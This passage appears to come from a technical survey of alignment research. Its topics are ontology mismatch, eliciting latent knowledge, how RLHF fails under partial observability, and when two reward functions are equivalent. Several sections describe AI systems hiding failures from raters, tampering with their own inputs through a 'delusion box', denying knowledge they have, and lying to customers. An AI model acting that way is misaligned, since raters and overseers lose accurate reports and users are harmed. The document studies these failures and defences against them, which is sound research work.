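| User gone | A (60%), D (40%) | 5.4 |

"User gone" combines A, in which the user has solved the problem and moved on, with D, in which the user has given up. The assistant cannot prefer A to D because its model does not distinguish them. The average of 5.4 depends on the share of departing users who had solved their problems. If that share rose above 75%, "user gone" would score higher than C. The share depends on how much the assistant helps, so the ranking could change even if nobody's preferences did.

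A human concept may also have several possible matches. A zero balance, an agreed repayment plan and a user who has stopped worrying could all match "problem solved", and for most users they might occur together. Other concepts may have no single match. Many psychologists think of depression as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, and a system that modelled each symptom separately might have no variable for depression, even though people want less depression.

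### Translating utilities into a new model

A single system can face the same problem when it learns. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose programmers define its utility function in terms of a model they understand, and which then adopts a better model. Suppose the agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its old model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. A quantum model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so the agent cannot evaluate its plans until it has translated the goal into the new model's terms.

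De Blanc translates utilities through a probabilistic mapping φ. For each state s of the new model, φ gives the probability that s corresponds to each state t of the old one. The utility of s is then an average:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t given s) × U_old(t)

De Blanc chooses φ using only the structure of the two models, meaning how actions change the state and what the agent observes in each state. He also looks for a second mapping, from the old model to the new one. A good pair of mappings lets either model stand in for the other. For example, we can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and compare it with the new model's prediction. De Blanc measures the differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. He adds up the differences in both directions,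 and a computer search adjusts the mappings to make the total as small as it can.

He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns there are five squares. The best mapping the search found matches the ends with the ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle square corresponds to the old second and third with probability about one half each. The agent's goal becomes the right end of the longer corridor, as we would hope.

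In that example, only one square has any value. If we instead give the four old squares utilities of 0, 2, 6 and 10, the new middle square gets 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4, and the five new squares have utilities of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10.

There is not always a single best mapping. De Blanc's search reached different mappings from different random starting points, and he kept the best of ten. A more thorough search would not help if two mappings scored exactly the same. Suppose the old model has one state for a contented user and another for a user who pretends to be contented. Both users send the same messages, respond the same way to everything the assistant does, and stay as they are. The new model also has two such states, P and Q. Matching the contented user to P fits exactly as well as matching them to Q. If contentment has a utility of 1 and pretence a utility of 0, P is worth 1 under one mapping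 and 0 under the other. Averaging the two mappings gives both states 0.5, which makes the agent indifferent to whether the user is contented.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite list of states and takes too much computation when the list is long. Researchers have no such list for a modern neural network. His paper is therefore more useful for stating the problem precisely than for translating the goals of real systems.

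### Defining utility on sensory input

An agent can change its model of the world and still have the same camera and microphone. If its utility function were defined directly on their input, it would not need to be translated for the new model. But designers usually care about the world outside the agent, and the input is only a proxy for it.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, recounts an argument by Ring and Orseau that agents that maximize reward will tamper with their input. They imagine a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with any others. If the highest possible reward is 1 and the agent believes the box exists with probability p, trying to use the box is worth at least p. Ignoring it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), where r is the average reward the agent could earn without the box. With r = 0.8, using the box is better once p is above 5/6,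 and an agent that explores can become almost certain that the box exists. For an assistant whose utility is the satisfaction score in a log file, permission to edit the file would serve as a delusion box.

Hibbard proposes defining utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, and then calculates utility from the variables in that model. In his main example, the environment has three yes-or-no variables. The agent observes two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever it guesses the third correctly. It can work out the third from what it observed one step earlier. It can also override its own observations, but then it has to rely on old information. Because the environment departs from its usual pattern in 1% of steps, this makes its guesses worse, so the agent has a reason to keep its observations accurate.

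That reason disappears if the environment always follows the same pattern, because the agent could learn the pattern once and then no longer need observations. Hibbard also argues from examples and does not prove that the approach works for a broad class of agents.

Hibbard's proposal brings back the matching problem, because designers have to specify the variable they care about before the agent has learned its model. In the example, they specify "the variable that the agent does not observe", which would fail if there were two such variables or none. To keep a man named John Smith healthy, they might supply his name, his photograph and a description of health. Hibbard expects designers to be able to make such specifications flexible enough. This is plausible for recognising John Smith but less so for recognising whether he is happy, since a description of happy behaviour also fits someone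 who is pretending.

### The pointers problem

A friend's happiness is a latent variable, meaning people infer it and never observe it directly. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that most of what people value is latent in this way. People care about the variable's true value, not just their estimate of it. Someone who hopes a missing friend is living happily may never find out, but would not want an AI system to forge a reassuring letter.

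This makes it hard to say what a person's utility function applies to. Wentworth concludes that it applies to variables in the person's own model of the world, some of which may correspond to nothing real, such as the happiness of ghosts. It does not apply to what the person sees and hears, because the letter would then be as good as the friend's happiness. It also does not apply to a complete physical description of the world, since people cared about their friends long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

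The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, the variables in a person's model of the world that their values depend on correspond to in the world or in another model. An AI system that uses the person's model will make poor predictions wherever that model is wrong. If it uses its own model, the person's values may be undefined. Even a perfectly rational person's values cannot be fully inferred from their choices. For example, most people value the happiness of strangers whom they will never affect, but nobody can tell from their choices how much they value it.

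Asking people to rank the system's possible actions may not avoid the problem, because they would have to predict the results, which they often cannot do. Some actions may also not fit into their model of the world. Wentworth gives the example of explaining genetic engineering to someone from a premodern society.

In a comment on the post, Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, argued that the system should use people's beliefs as well as their values. An AI system that believes the moon is made of blue cheese could make plans that a person has good reason to distrust, even if it has a perfect copy of that person's utility function. Using the person's beliefs loses nothing if they trust the system's model, because those beliefs already recommend relying on it. Since people's actual beliefs are often badly wrong, Demski means the beliefs they would endorse on reflection. The same approach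 applies when something people value, such as ghosts, turns out not to be real. People have often made such discoveries, and the system should learn how they think one ought to respond.

This protects people from a system that overrules them because of its own mistakes. But someone still has to determine what people would endorse, which is as hard as determining their idealised choices. Wentworth replied that a general method of matching variables probably exists, provided it can report an error when there is no match. He agreed that the philosophical question of what to do after an error would remain.

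Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, gave a formal version in a review of the post. It starts from a coarse model on which the person's utility function is defined, for example one with the states "in debt" and "free of debt". The coarse model leaves open exactly how likely each change of state is. Each hypothesis about the world is a more detailed model with its own map to the coarse states. One hypothesis might map the detailed states "balance paid" and "balance written off" to "free of debt", and "balance in dispute" to "in debt". A detailed state has the same utility as the coarse state it maps to. Kosoy's agent considers only hypotheses that already include such a map, so it doesn't have to look for a translation after changing its model, as de Blanc's agent does.

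Like Demski, Kosoy wants the AI system to share the person's prior, meaning the probabilities the person gives to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. She argues that the system could still do better than the person because it has different inputs and outputs, including access to a computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses. She leaves open what such a system can guarantee when two hypotheses predict the same observations but imply different utilities, as in the case of P and Q.

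### Understanding a concept and pursuing it

Richard Ngo, also commenting on the post, objected that an advanced AI system will probably understand what people mean by English words, so we could find the right variable in its model by describing what we want. Wentworth answered that the system also has to act on that understanding. Suppose developers train a system to get a person to press a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The system may know exactly what the person wants but still deliver a design whose side effects the person will notice only after pressing the button.

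Ngo accepted this but considered it a separate problem, about motivation. Wentworth replied that developers need to know which variable in the system is the right one, or have some other way of picking it out, before they can reward the system for pursuing it. Another commenter doubted that the system's concepts would match people's words so easily, since its concept of a fusion generator might leave out the safety features that people take for granted.

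Language models have since strengthened Ngo's side of the argument, at least for everyday concepts. They can usually interpret "a solved problem" as the user means it, and can discuss doubtful cases. This helps researchers who elicit utilities by describing outcomes in words, because the model translates the descriptions into its own concepts. But a different variable in the same model, such as whether the debt still comes up in conversation, may guide the assistant's behaviour.

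Researchers can test whether an assistant acts on its concept of a solved problem by using cases where users stop mentioning problems that remain unsolved. For example, some users stop mentioning their debts because they have given up. If the assistant describes their problems as unsolved when asked, but stops offering help as though the problems were solved, it has the concept but does not act on it.

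### When a shared concept is guaranteed

Some evidence suggests that different minds tend to form the same concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, that neural networks seem to represent many concepts people recognise, and that different networks largely converge on similar representations. They ask when one agent can be certain that its latent variable is a function of another agent's, whatever model the other agent uses.

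Their theorem concerns two agents that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a latent variable that fully explains the connection between the observations. The first agent's variable, Λ, is then guaranteed to be a function of the other agent's if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
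- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. Redundancy is necessary because the other agent might use X₁ or X₂ as its latent variable, so Λ has to be a function of each. The conditions are sufficient because redundancy makes Λ part of the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and any variable that fully explains their connection must carry all of that information.

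The amount a user owes nearly meets both conditions. The user's and the lender's records both show it, and the other details in one set may have little to do with those in the other. A system that fully explains how the two sets of records are connected must then contain enough information to work out the debt, even if it has no variable with that name.

The theorem also covers approximate cases. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, with every possible bias equally likely. The majority result in one batch nearly always matches the majority in the other. Knowing one leaves an average of about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result.

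Happiness fits the conditions less well than debt. A friend's diary may reveal sadness that the friend's face does not, in which case redundancy fails for those two observations. The guarantee is weakest for feelings that people hide, which can matter a great deal for their welfare. Even for a natural latent, the theorem establishes only that a translation exists, and someone still has to find it.

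### Asking the system what it knows

If a system has information that people lack, we might hope to train it to answer questions truthfully. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examine this with an imaginary AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would replace the diamond with a convincing fake. To predict the video correctly, the system must have accounted for the replacement, so its internal computations contain information that the video does not show.

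The researchers consider adding a "reporter", a part of the network that reads those computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People would train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. This training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. A direct translator reports where the diamond is according to the system's model, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

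| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it on camera | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes |

The training data can only include cases like the first two, so training doesn't favor the translator over the simulator. If people sometimes label a case wrongly, the simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

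Christiano and colleagues look for ways to favour the translator, and for cases in which each way fails:

- Penalise complicated reporters, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the system's own model is much larger than the human one, translating it may be more complicated than simulating a person.
- Penalise slow reporters, since a translator can look up what the system has already computed. But with a very large model, the looking up may take longer than the simulation.
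- Check whether answers to different questions are consistent. But a reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent in every way that people can check.

People could also improve the labels. Those who operate the vault could set up tricks that would fool an observer, and AI assistants could teach people more about how the vault works. Both would let people label more cases correctly, but a reporter could still simulate the best-informed person. In the worst case, the best model for predicting the video has no parts that correspond to diamonds or thieves. People who adopted that model could predict the video without being able to tell whether the diamond was safe.

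Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it would fail, so some of the rejected methods may work well on real systems. Christiano estimated a 50% chance that a method exists that works even in the worst case.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved that one broad class of methods cannot guarantee honest answers, which they define as answers that give the value the system considers most probable. Suppose the evaluator, whether a person or a program, makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. A training method that has no preference among systems that perform equally well in training may then produce one that simulates the evaluator. This result does not depend on ontology mismatch, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers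 use the same variables. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs as well as possible in all situations will simulate the evaluator.

The theorem establishes that training on perfect feedback might go wrong, but not how often. It also doesn't rule out methods that use something besides behaviour to choose between systems. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes training a language model under evaluators of varying quality while telling it how good each one is. In deployment, developers ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. This may draw out knowledge that ordinary training leaves unused. But no ideal evaluator provided training examples, so the method still relies on the model extrapolating as its developers intended.

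### Reading knowledge from the network

Developers could instead look for the knowledge in the network's activations, using probes like those trained to estimate utilities. To test this, they need models whose hidden knowledge they already know. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes two experiments with such models. Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Probes in the middle layers could often recover the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it.

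*MechELK* (2026) adds a check for signals that merely accompany the truth. The method first locates features in the activations that may carry the knowledge, then changes activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected before extracting an answer. This produced 34% fewer false positives than probing directly. It also did 13.8% better than an earlier unsupervised method at detecting models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. It can still fail when a model spreads a piece of knowledge over several layers.

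These experiments work because the researchers know the right answers. A developer could similarly check a probe for "debt paid" against the lender's records, but no such records exist for whether a user is contented. A probe trained on users' own reports might detect contentment, or it might detect what users are likely to report. The two would differ most for users who hide how they feel.

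## Judging outcomes that people see only in part

A user who wrongly believes that a debt is gone may report the same life satisfaction as one whose debt really is gone. Raters' comparisons have the same weakness. RLHF uses them to connect an AI system's reward to people's interests, but raters can judge only what they see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a case from 2017 in which developers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and people rated videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters approved because they thought it had grasped the ball.

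A language model assistant may read web pages, run programs and edit files while the person rating it sees only the final answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what happens when developers train a system on such ratings.

### What the rater rewards

Let s be everything that happens during a task, and let G(s) be its return, which here means what the outcome is really worth to the rater. The rater sees only part of s, the observation O(s). From this the rater forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each course of events s′ that might have produced the observation. The rater then judges the task by its expected return under that belief:

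G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ given O(s)) × G(s′)

The rater's comparisons follow the logistic choice model, with G_obs as the utility. Lang and colleagues consider this model optimistic because real people also make other mistakes. If raters saw everything, enough comparisons would determine G up to a constant. If they see only part of what happens, and the same events always produce the same observation, ordinary RLHF learns G_obs up to a constant. Training then favours outcomes that look good to raters, even when other outcomes are better.

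Suppose, to take an invented example, that an assistant has to send a repayment plan to a user's lender. The task is worth 6 to the user if it succeeds and −3 if it visibly fails. It is worth −4 if it fails unseen, because the user doesn't know to try again. The lender sends no confirmation, so success and unseen failure look the same. When no failure is visible, the user gives probability p to success and scores both cases

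6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4

An unseen failure scores higher than a visible one when p is above 0.1, so even a user who is 85% sure that silence means failure rewards the assistant for concealing a failure. At p = 0.8, an unseen success and an unseen failure both score 4, so the user underestimates the success by 2 and overestimates the failure by 8.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error E⁺ and an underestimation error E⁻:

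E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

For a policy π, let J(π) be the average true return, J_obs(π) the average return as it appears to the rater, and Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) the average errors. Two kinds of bad behaviour are then possible, relative to some reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy makes the rater overestimate more, and it looks better. In symbols, Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref).
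- Overjustification: the policy makes the rater underestimate less, but it is really worse. In symbols, Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref).

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive, and overjustification can be entirely honest. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The adviser is better informed, but the meeting leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

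To see both behaviours in the invented example, suppose the assistant can also document a success with a full record. Reading the record takes the user time, which lowers the value of the success from 6 to 5. If the task succeeds half the time and p = 0.8, the possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | J (true) | J_obs (apparent) | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave failures visible | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
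| Hide failures | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Leave failures visible, document successes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hide failures, document successes | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 0 |

The policy that looks best is the worst of the four. Compared with leaving failures visible, it shows both deceptive inflation and overjustification. If the user is more trusting (p above 0.9), documenting successes no longer makes a policy look better, so the best-looking policy only hides failures. Hiding failures stops helping in the same way when the user is very suspicious (p below 0.1), and the best-looking policy then only documents successes.

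Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two behaviours must occur under fairly general conditions. Suppose the same events always produce the same observation. Let π_obs be a policy that makes outcomes look as good as possible to people without making them as good as possible, and let π* be one that makes outcomes as good as possible without making them look as good as possible. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

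The proof rests on one equation, which holds for every policy:

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

π_obs looks better than π* but is worse, so the right-hand side is larger for π_obs. The left-hand side must be larger too, so π_obs must cause more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation combined with a better appearance is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation combined with a lower true return is called overjustification. In the table, J_obs − J rises by 5 between the first policy and the last, with 4 coming from extra overestimation and 1 from reduced underestimation.

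The theorem does not give the size of the loss, and it concerns the best possible policies, which training seldom finds. Overestimation alone does not show that training produced a bad policy. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which people overestimate the truly optimal policy, and others in which they underestimate a bad one.

### Could raters avoid the problem?

The mismatch would disappear if raters knew exactly what policy the system follows and updated their beliefs perfectly. If the user knew that the assistant always leaves failures visible, they could be certain that a task with no visible failure had succeeded. If the user knew that the assistant hides failures, p would be 0.5, and every task would score 1, which is the policy's true average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The policy changes during training, and raters would have to keep up with every change.

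Raters who see outcomes only in part cannot always correct for this by choosing differently. Lang and colleagues describe a choice between three actions, a, b and c, where c is the best. The result of c usually looks the same to the rater as the result of b, but c occasionally produces the result of a. No preference between the two appearances leads training to select c. If the rater favours the appearance that b and c usually share, training selects b, because b always produces it. If the rater favours the appearance of a, training selects a.

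### Tests with a simulated rater

Lang and colleagues tested their predictions on two small tasks. In each, an agent installs one program and can then try to install a second, while a simulated rater sees only a log. In the first task, the agent can keep errors out of the log. Installing both programs is worth 11, installing only the first is worth 1, and failing at the second brings the total to −4, or −5 if the agent hides the failure. In the second task, a successful second installation normally leaves no entry in the log. The agent can prove its success by producing a long log, but the rater dislikes reading it.

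The researchers fitted a reward function to the simulated rater's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible event sequences, then computed the best policy for that reward function. They did this once with ordinary RLHF and once with a version that accounted for the rater's beliefs.

| Task | Chance that the second installation succeeds | What the rater believes about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models beliefs |
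|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Hides failures | Hides failures |
| First | 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Tries the second program openly | Stops after the first program (best) |
| Second | 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Skips the second program | Installs it with a normal log (best) |
| Second | 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Installs it with a long log | Installs it with a normal log (best) |

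Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. In the second row, trying the second program is worth −2.5 on average, compared with 1 for stopping after the first. But the rater suspects that a silent log hides a failure and scores stopping at −4.4. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it is not hiding anything.

The researchers also varied the rater's beliefs and the size of the penalties to see when ordinary RLHF would switch from one behaviour to another. The results matched the theory exactly in the first task and with four exceptions in the second. These experiments confirm the mathematics, but they are weak evidence about people, because the simulated rater follows the assumed model perfectly.

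### What known beliefs reveal

The version that models beliefs works backwards. It looks for a return function that would lead somebody with the rater's beliefs to make the observed choices. In the repayment example, suppose developers know that p = 0.8. For simplicity, suppose they also have the user's scores, and not just comparisons. If x is the value of an undocumented success and y the value of an unseen failure, the score of 4 tells them only that

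0.8x + 0.2y = 4

The true values, x = 6 and y = −4, fit this equation, but so do x = 3 and y = 8. With the second pair, the assistant's best option would be to fail and hide the failure. More ratings of the same kind would not help show which pair is correct.

Lang and colleagues describe everything that fits the rater's choices. A return function is compatible with them if and only if it has the form G + G′ + c, where G is the true return function, c is a constant, and G′ meets two conditions:

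- The rater's expected value of G′ is zero for every observation.
- Some reward function produces G′ as its return.

The functions G′ that meet both conditions form a linear subspace, which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. If this subspace contains only zero, the choices determine the return function up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

The second condition can remove the ambiguity because the same rewards contribute to many different courses of events. Suppose developers know that reading a full record always lowers the user's score by 1. A documented success scores 5, so a success without the record must be worth 6, and the equation then gives y = −4. The ambiguity disappears in a similar way in the second installation task. In the first task, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had arranged to keep errors out of the log. The ratings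 therefore determine only the average value of these two cases, and a learned reward function could assign an arbitrarily high value to a success in which the agent was ready to hide errors. This is why modelling beliefs failed in the first row of the table. The second row had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck. In another example, some return functions that fit the feedback lead to policies even worse than the one that looks best to the rater.

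Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return function, but the errors in the beliefs may have to be very small. If developers know that x = 6 but assume p = 0.77 instead of 0.8, they calculate y = (4 − 0.77 × 6)/0.23 = −2.7. An unseen failure then seems better than a visible one, which is worth −3, so the assistant again has a reason to hide failures.

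Knowing people's beliefs this precisely is hard, because beliefs vary from person to person and biases can distort them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. They studied people who evaluated a model's answers knowing that it was usually but not always right. The researchers also reanalysed data from earlier work with more optimistic conclusions about simple ways of helping people check a model's answers. Part of the success in that earlier work probably came from evaluators knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

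### Beliefs about features

Raters are also unlikely to assign a probability to every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program has a security flaw. The true return is the sum of the person's values for the features, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. The person's rating uses the same values, but weights them by how strongly the person believes each feature is present. Developers who know these believed strengths can solve for the values.

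In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories:

| Story | Features Alice sees, with their strengths | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule-breaking (1), moral lessons (1) | −3 |
| 2 | Non-linear storytelling (1), moral lessons (1) | 1 |
| 3 | Scariness (1), moral lessons (1) | 0 |
| 4 | Non-linear storytelling (3), moral lessons (2) | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together show that Alice values non-linear storytelling at 2 and moral lessons at −1. The other two stories then show that she values rule-breaking at −2 and scariness at 1. Developers could then use the features of any other story to estimate how much she would like it.

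Four ratings are enough here because the stories give information about every feature. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the person believes they have seen. Those beliefs don't all have to be correct. In another example from Lang and Forré, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses the security flaw in one of them. The ratings then contain no information about how bad security flaws are, so a reward function that favours such flaws would fit the ratings perfectly. Adding a fifth piece of code, in which the evaluator notices a flaw, removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the earlier flaw. But developers need to know which flaws the evaluator noticed. If nobody ever notices a kind of harm, the ratings will contain no information about it, however many people supply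 them.

Developers will rarely know exactly which features people use. Lang and Forré show that a substitute model of the person's beliefs can be good enough if it covers the true one, meaning that it can reproduce both the true returns and the person's ratings whatever values the person has. If the substitute also has no ambiguity, every set of values in it that reproduces the ratings gives the correct return function. However, a more flexible substitute has at least as much ambiguity as the true model and may have more. Prior knowledge can reduce the ambiguity. In a small grid world with a hand and a button, where the rater sees only a view from below, the ambiguity disappears if the researchers assume that rotating or reflecting the scene does not change its value.

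Lang and Forré propose a practical version that uses a large neural network's activations as the features. Developers would train a linear probe to predict people's ratings from the network's activations when it reads what the raters saw. They would then apply the probe to the network's activations when it reads the full record of events, and use the resulting scores to train the AI system.

For this to work, the features people care about must be linear functions of the activations, and the network must misread the observations in the same way as the raters. The second requirement is easiest to meet when raters lack information, because the network can lack it too. When raters instead lack skill, Lang and Forré suggest telling the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of the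 proposal. A network can imitate a person's answers without its activations reflecting that person's beliefs.

If raters lack only information, the main change from ordinary RLHF is that the reward model is no longer trained on the full record when raters saw only part of it, so it cannot learn directly that hidden failures deserve good scores. In the repayment example, it could learn from visible failures that a failure is worth −3 and then recognise a hidden failure in the full record. It would not learn that concealment makes the outcome worse for the user by another 1 unless some users had found out about hidden failures and rated them. Lang and Forré did not test the proposal, and suggest starting with simulated people whose features and beliefs are known.

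### Later tests with language models

Raters also can't see the future, and what an assistant tells them can affect what they expect. Lang and colleagues excluded this influence by assuming that observations depend only on the state of the environment. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied it in *RLHS*, using simulated customers who asked an AI assistant for shopping advice. The assistant could see a table of product features that the customers couldn't. A customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable one cost $400 gave a utility of 0.8.

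When the researchers trained a Llama model on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero, meaning that customers would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the assistant told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it, although none did.

The researchers then had a language model simulate what happened after the purchase, and showed the evaluator this outcome before collecting ratings. Satisfaction and true utility rose together, and utility ended above zero. Even an inaccurate simulation can help if its errors do not depend on what the assistant told the customer, because the assistant then gains nothing by raising false hopes. A larger Llama model played the customers and evaluators during training, but a study with human participants also found that this method improved both utility and satisfaction.

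Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, doubt that anyone can specify people's beliefs by hand for open-ended tasks. They instead train a second model, the monitor, to look for deception in the full record of what an agent did. A separate verifier checks each case the monitor flags, and the agent loses reward when the verifier confirms one. In experiments with small language models, this reduced deception and improved task performance, even when the monitor was less capable than the agent.

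The penalty must outweigh what the agent gains by hiding a failure. In the repayment example with p = 0.8, a hidden failure scores 7 more than a visible one, so the penalty must be more than 7 if the monitor catches every hidden failure, and more than 14 if it catches half of them. The record must also contain evidence of the failure. If only the agent's activations contain that evidence, developers again face the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

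## Measuring the distance between two objectives

Suppose developers have two reward functions on the same states, one for what an AI system pursues and one for how well its user fares. Comparing them by subtracting one from the other or calculating their correlation can mislead, because reward functions with very different numbers can favour the same behaviour, and those with similar numbers can favour opposite behaviour.

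Comparing how the two functions rank policies is safer. A reward function ranks each policy π by its expected return, J(π), with the highest first. If two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, the best policy for one is also the best for the other.

### Changes that do not affect the ranking

Skalse and Abate have proved that two reward functions rank all policies alike in a given environment if and only if some combination of these changes turns one into the other:

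- Positive scaling: multiply every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping: choose a number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.
- Redistribution over successor states: change the rewards for an action's possible results without changing the action's expected reward.

As with utilities, multiplying rewards by a positive constant doesn't change how they rank policies. Designers use shaping to make training easier, for example by rewarding a robot for moving towards its goal. Over a whole run, almost everything that shaping adds cancels out. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the next adds γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state s₀, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount.

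To see how misleading the individual rewards can be, imagine a user who is always either at home with family ("home") or on the phone with an assistant ("app"). The assistant's policy determines which state comes next. Entering "home" pays 1, entering "app" pays 0, and γ is 0.9. Now shape these rewards with Φ(home) = −10 and Φ(app) = 0:

| Move | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
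|---|---|---|---|
| home to home | 1 | −9 + 10 = 1 | 2 |
| app to home | 1 | −9 − 0 = −9 | −8 |
| home to app | 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 10 |
| app to app | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

For a user who starts at home, the shaped return is always 10 higher than the original return, so both reward functions favour staying at home. Staying there forever has a return of 10 under the original rewards and 20 under the shaped ones. Moving to the app and staying there gives 0 and 10, while moving to the app for one step and then going home for good gives 9 and 19. The two functions agree even though the correlation between their rewards is −0.62 and the shaped rewards look like those of an assistant that lures people away from their families.

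Subtracting one set of rewards from the other works no better. The L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 13.5 between the original and shaped rewards, but only 2.8 between the original rewards and their exact opposites (−1 for entering "home").

Redistribution matters when an action can have several results. Suppose an assistant's advice solves a user's problem half the time. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure gives the advice an expected reward of 5, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 10 for failure. As long as the chance of success stays at one half, these two reward functions rank all policies the same way, even though one rewards failure. Two functions can therefore produce identical rankings while rewarding different outcomes.

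### What the data leave open

Some kinds of data cannot reveal whether a reward function has undergone such changes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function into observations. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then no amount of that data can distinguish R₁ from R₂. They treat each use of a reward function as another function, g, for example one that returns the best policy. The data are sufficient for the use if

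f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In other words, every reward function that fits the data must give the same answer. For several sources, they worked out which changes remain undetectable even with unlimited data:

| Data | Changes the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Which actions are optimal in each state | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy choices of actions (Boltzmann rationality, known β) | Shaping and redistribution |
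| Noisy comparisons of complete runs (logistic model, known β) | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; changes to rewards no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of run fragments of any length (logistic model, known β) | Changes to rewards for impossible moves |
| Preferences between gambles over complete runs | Positive scaling; shaping with the same potential in every starting state; changes to rewards no run can reach |

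Noisy comparisons can contain more information than perfectly consistent ones, which show only how the options rank. This advantage disappears if real mistakes do not follow the logistic model.

Most of this ambiguity is harmless for developers who only want the best policy in the environment where they collected the data. Consistent comparisons are an exception, because they give only an order, which is not enough to choose between gambles. Comparing an AI system's objective with welfare requires more information, because it concerns the ranking of all policies, and knowing which actions are optimal does not determine that ranking.

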